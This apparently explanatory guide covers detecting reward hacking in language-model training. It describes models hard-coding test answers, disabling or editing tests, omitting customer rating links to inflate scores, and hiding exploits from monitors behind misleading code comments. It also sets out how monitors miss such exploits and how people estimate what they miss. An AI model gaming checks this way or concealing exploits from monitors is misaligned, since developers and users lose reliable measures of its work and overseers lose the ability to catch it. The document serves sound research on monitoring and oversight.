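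If a search for exploits finds none, a stronger attacker or repeated searches might still find some. Rajan had two models attack the same 49 programming tasks with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs but on 35 across all three, so each run missed at least six tasks that the model could exploit.

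Extensive repairs can still leave many loopholes. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a collection of 731 programming tasks, spent 404 hours of engineers' time on a second version, repairing or removing 480 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 23. For one task, it had to add a security setting that rejects dangerous arguments, but its program rejected only the two arguments that appear in the tests.

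When developers repair a reward by adding a test, they also have to check that the test accepts the reference fix and rejects the exploit. Rajan had a language model write such tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix, so a model trained on them would have lost reward for correct work.

Rajan also asked a language model to judge whether each new test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the "blocked" verdicts by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. In one round, the judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as now sound, but only one was. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, relied on such verdicts and reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired. Rajan corrected it after running the tests.

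### A monitor outside the reward

Once training resumes, the model may find exploits that the search missed. Developers need a monitor to detect them, and its results are more reliable if they don't affect the reward. Otherwise, training favours exploits that the monitor misses. In the toy environments of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising detected exploits left almost only undetectable ones.

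The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to use both kinds of monitor. One language model judged every submission that passed the tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received no reward. Other judges looked for faults in the tasks, checking whether successful solutions had used gaps in the tests and whether the hidden tests required something the task never mentioned. The developers also looked for nearly identical submissions that had received different scores, a sign of unreliable scoring.

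Xiaomi reported that the share of attempts with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout the final training of both MiMo models. But the grader that confirmed the hacks also set their reward to zero, so the low figure could mean that exploits were rare, or that the models had learned forms the grader did not recognise. Xiaomi also audited attempts separately during training and used the results to repair environments, which puts less pressure on the models to evade detection than setting the reward to zero.

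A second monitor adds little if it misses the same exploits as the first. If both are language models that read the same explanations, an explanation that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Developers could instead show the second monitor only a record of which files changed, or only the code without its comments, which exposed far more exploits in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

To estimate how much a monitor catches, developers need exploits that they can identify without it. They can get these by planting loopholes deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known loopholes to existing tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one. In an earlier use of the method, the loophole was a hidden file containing the solution, and any attempt to read it counted as a hack.

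For example, if a model uses planted loopholes 200 times after a patch and the monitor flags 160 of those attempts, the monitor catches 80% of them. A flagged rate of 1% on ordinary tasks would then correspond to a true rate of 1.25%. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted exploits resemble natural ones. A model might read a solution file openly but disguise a hard-coded answer, and the monitor could catch the first much more often than the second. Developers also have to measure the monitor's catch rate again with the patched model, because it may have changed.

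### Harder tasks, other exploits and other settings

A patch that works on the training tasks may fail on other tasks. One reason is that the other tasks may be harder, and exploits become more attractive as honest work succeeds less often.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard versions have the same loopholes, but they contain two to ten times as much data, include misleading files, and set tighter limits on time and memory. Solving a hard version honestly typically takes 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, but they used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of attempts at the hard ones, respectively. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest in the test, rose from 13.9% to 22.3%.

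Each increase from zero is small enough to be chance, but the rate rose in all 13 models. If difficulty made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise only once in 8,192 tests. So a developer who finds no exploits on easy tasks still has to test hard ones, leaving the loopholes open to see whether the model still exploits them.

The model may also have moved to exploits that the patch did not target. To test for this, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a collection of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty scoring program, and the collection also has a secure one for comparison. The researchers trained several models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13.

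When the researchers asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit about 25% of the time and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. Two models with similar ability to cheat can therefore differ greatly in how often they do it. Developers need to measure both ability and frequency, because a model can remain able to cheat after it stops doing so, as Beigi and colleagues' model did.

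Developers could test a patch with the design EleutherAI used to study how reward hacking spreads, by reserving some types of exploit that neither the patch nor the monitor was built to handle. EleutherAI did not test a patch itself. If the original exploit declines while the reserved ones become more common, the patch has probably caused displacement. If all of them decline, the improvement extends beyond the loophole that the developers fixed. The test doesn't cover types of exploit that nobody thought to include.

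Some exploits occur outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one of these five, a customer service model had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The model could get higher ratings by leaving out the link after talking to an angry customer. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. A monitor that read one conversation at a time could not distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight.

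The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first further to reason. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Much of the models' reinforcement learning had used mathematics and programming, so the effect appears to have carried over to unrelated work, though less strongly. Tests limited to programming would miss this wider effect, both before and after a patch.

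### Attempts that raised no flag

Every check so far can miss an exploit that nobody anticipated. The remaining check is to have people read a random sample of attempts that no monitor flagged. This also gives a direct estimate of how much monitoring misses on ordinary tasks.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* manually reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flags were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 6% of all unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The benchmark reported an average exploit rate of 6.5% in ordinary environments, so this sample alone cannot rule out that nearly as many exploits went unflagged. The benchmark's rates are therefore lower bounds.

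As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n attempts contains no exploits, the exploit rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It takes about 300 exploit-free attempts to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

Reviewers should also read some flagged attempts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, a flagged rate of 1% could mean the exploit is gone. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so a second person should check a few dismissed warnings.

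In a December 2025 account published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hamin and Edelman described such a review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search for cheating in records it had collected of AI agents taking programming and computer security tests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded by cheating.

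| Test | What the agents did | Share of attempts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

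People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI found, but CAISI warns that its search could have missed others. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks, and CAISI found seven attempts that succeeded by cheating, or about one in 350. A reviewer who read 50 of those attempts at random would probably have found none of the seven. Cheating was more common on CVE-Bench because several models found the same few loopholes.

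Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before scoring. Developers who count only successful exploits would miss this behaviour after a patch. Continued failed attempts would be an early sign that a patch had blocked an exploit without changing the policy, as Lu and colleagues' late repairs probably did.

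Reading everything by hand takes too long, so CAISI used reviewer models to narrow the search, as *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes. The models were deliberately oversensitive at first, flagging any use of the internet and any success that differed from the expected solution. People then read the flagged cases and refined the models' instructions. The models were more reliable when they had the intended solution, and CAISI combined the verdicts of several to limit the effect of any one model's mistakes. A targeted search like this finds more exploits per hour than reading a random sample, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common exploits are.

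Reviewers also need a definition of an exploit that they can apply consistently. According to CAISI's *Background* to the account, a measurement should depend on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it did. A reviewer can therefore count a hard-coded answer as an exploit without deciding what the model was trying to do.

### A worked decision

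Suppose developers find that a model writes programs that return stored answers to the tests it can see. They leave the loophole open but penalize the model when a monitor that reads its reasoning, code and comments detects this. After further training, they collect these results. The numbers are invented.

| Check | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged by the monitor in the reward | 10% | 1% |
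| Programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones | 20% | 19% |
| Attempts flagged by a second monitor, outside the reward, that reads only code | 9% | 8% |
| Exploits that people found in 300 random attempts without a flag from the first monitor | 4 | 27 |

People have also confirmed that the first monitor's flags were all correct. The hidden tests and the second monitor show almost no change after the patch, even though the share of attempts flagged by the first monitor fell from 10% to 1%. In the random sample taken after the patch, 27 of 300 unflagged attempts were exploits, or 9%. Unflagged attempts make up 99% of the total, so adding the flagged 1% gives a true exploit rate of about 10%. The same calculation gives about 11% before the patch. The first monitor therefore went from catching roughly nine exploits in ten to catching one in ten.

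With 27 exploits in a sample of 300, the true rate after the patch is probably between 7% and 14%, so a careful reviewer would conclude that the patch did not remove all the exploits.

To tell displacement from concealment, the reviewer has to read the 27 exploits. Suppose that 25 still return stored answers to the visible tests, but keep them in a table that the comments describe as a way to save computing time. The other two use a different loophole. The model is mostly using the original exploit in a form that the first monitor misses, so the reviewer would call that exploit concealed. If the 25 programs had instead copied a published solution from the internet, the reviewer would call the original exploit displaced.

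Developers would need much stronger results to conclude that the patch had removed the behavior. The 300 unflagged attempts would have to contain no exploits, and the model would have to fail the hidden tests no more often than a model that never had the loophole. It would also have to avoid using the loophole on harder tasks.

If the developers had only the monitor's flags and a sample of 30 unflagged attempts that contained no exploits, the reviewer would have to call the result undetermined. Even if 9% of unflagged attempts contained exploits, a sample of 30 would have about a 6% chance of including none of them.
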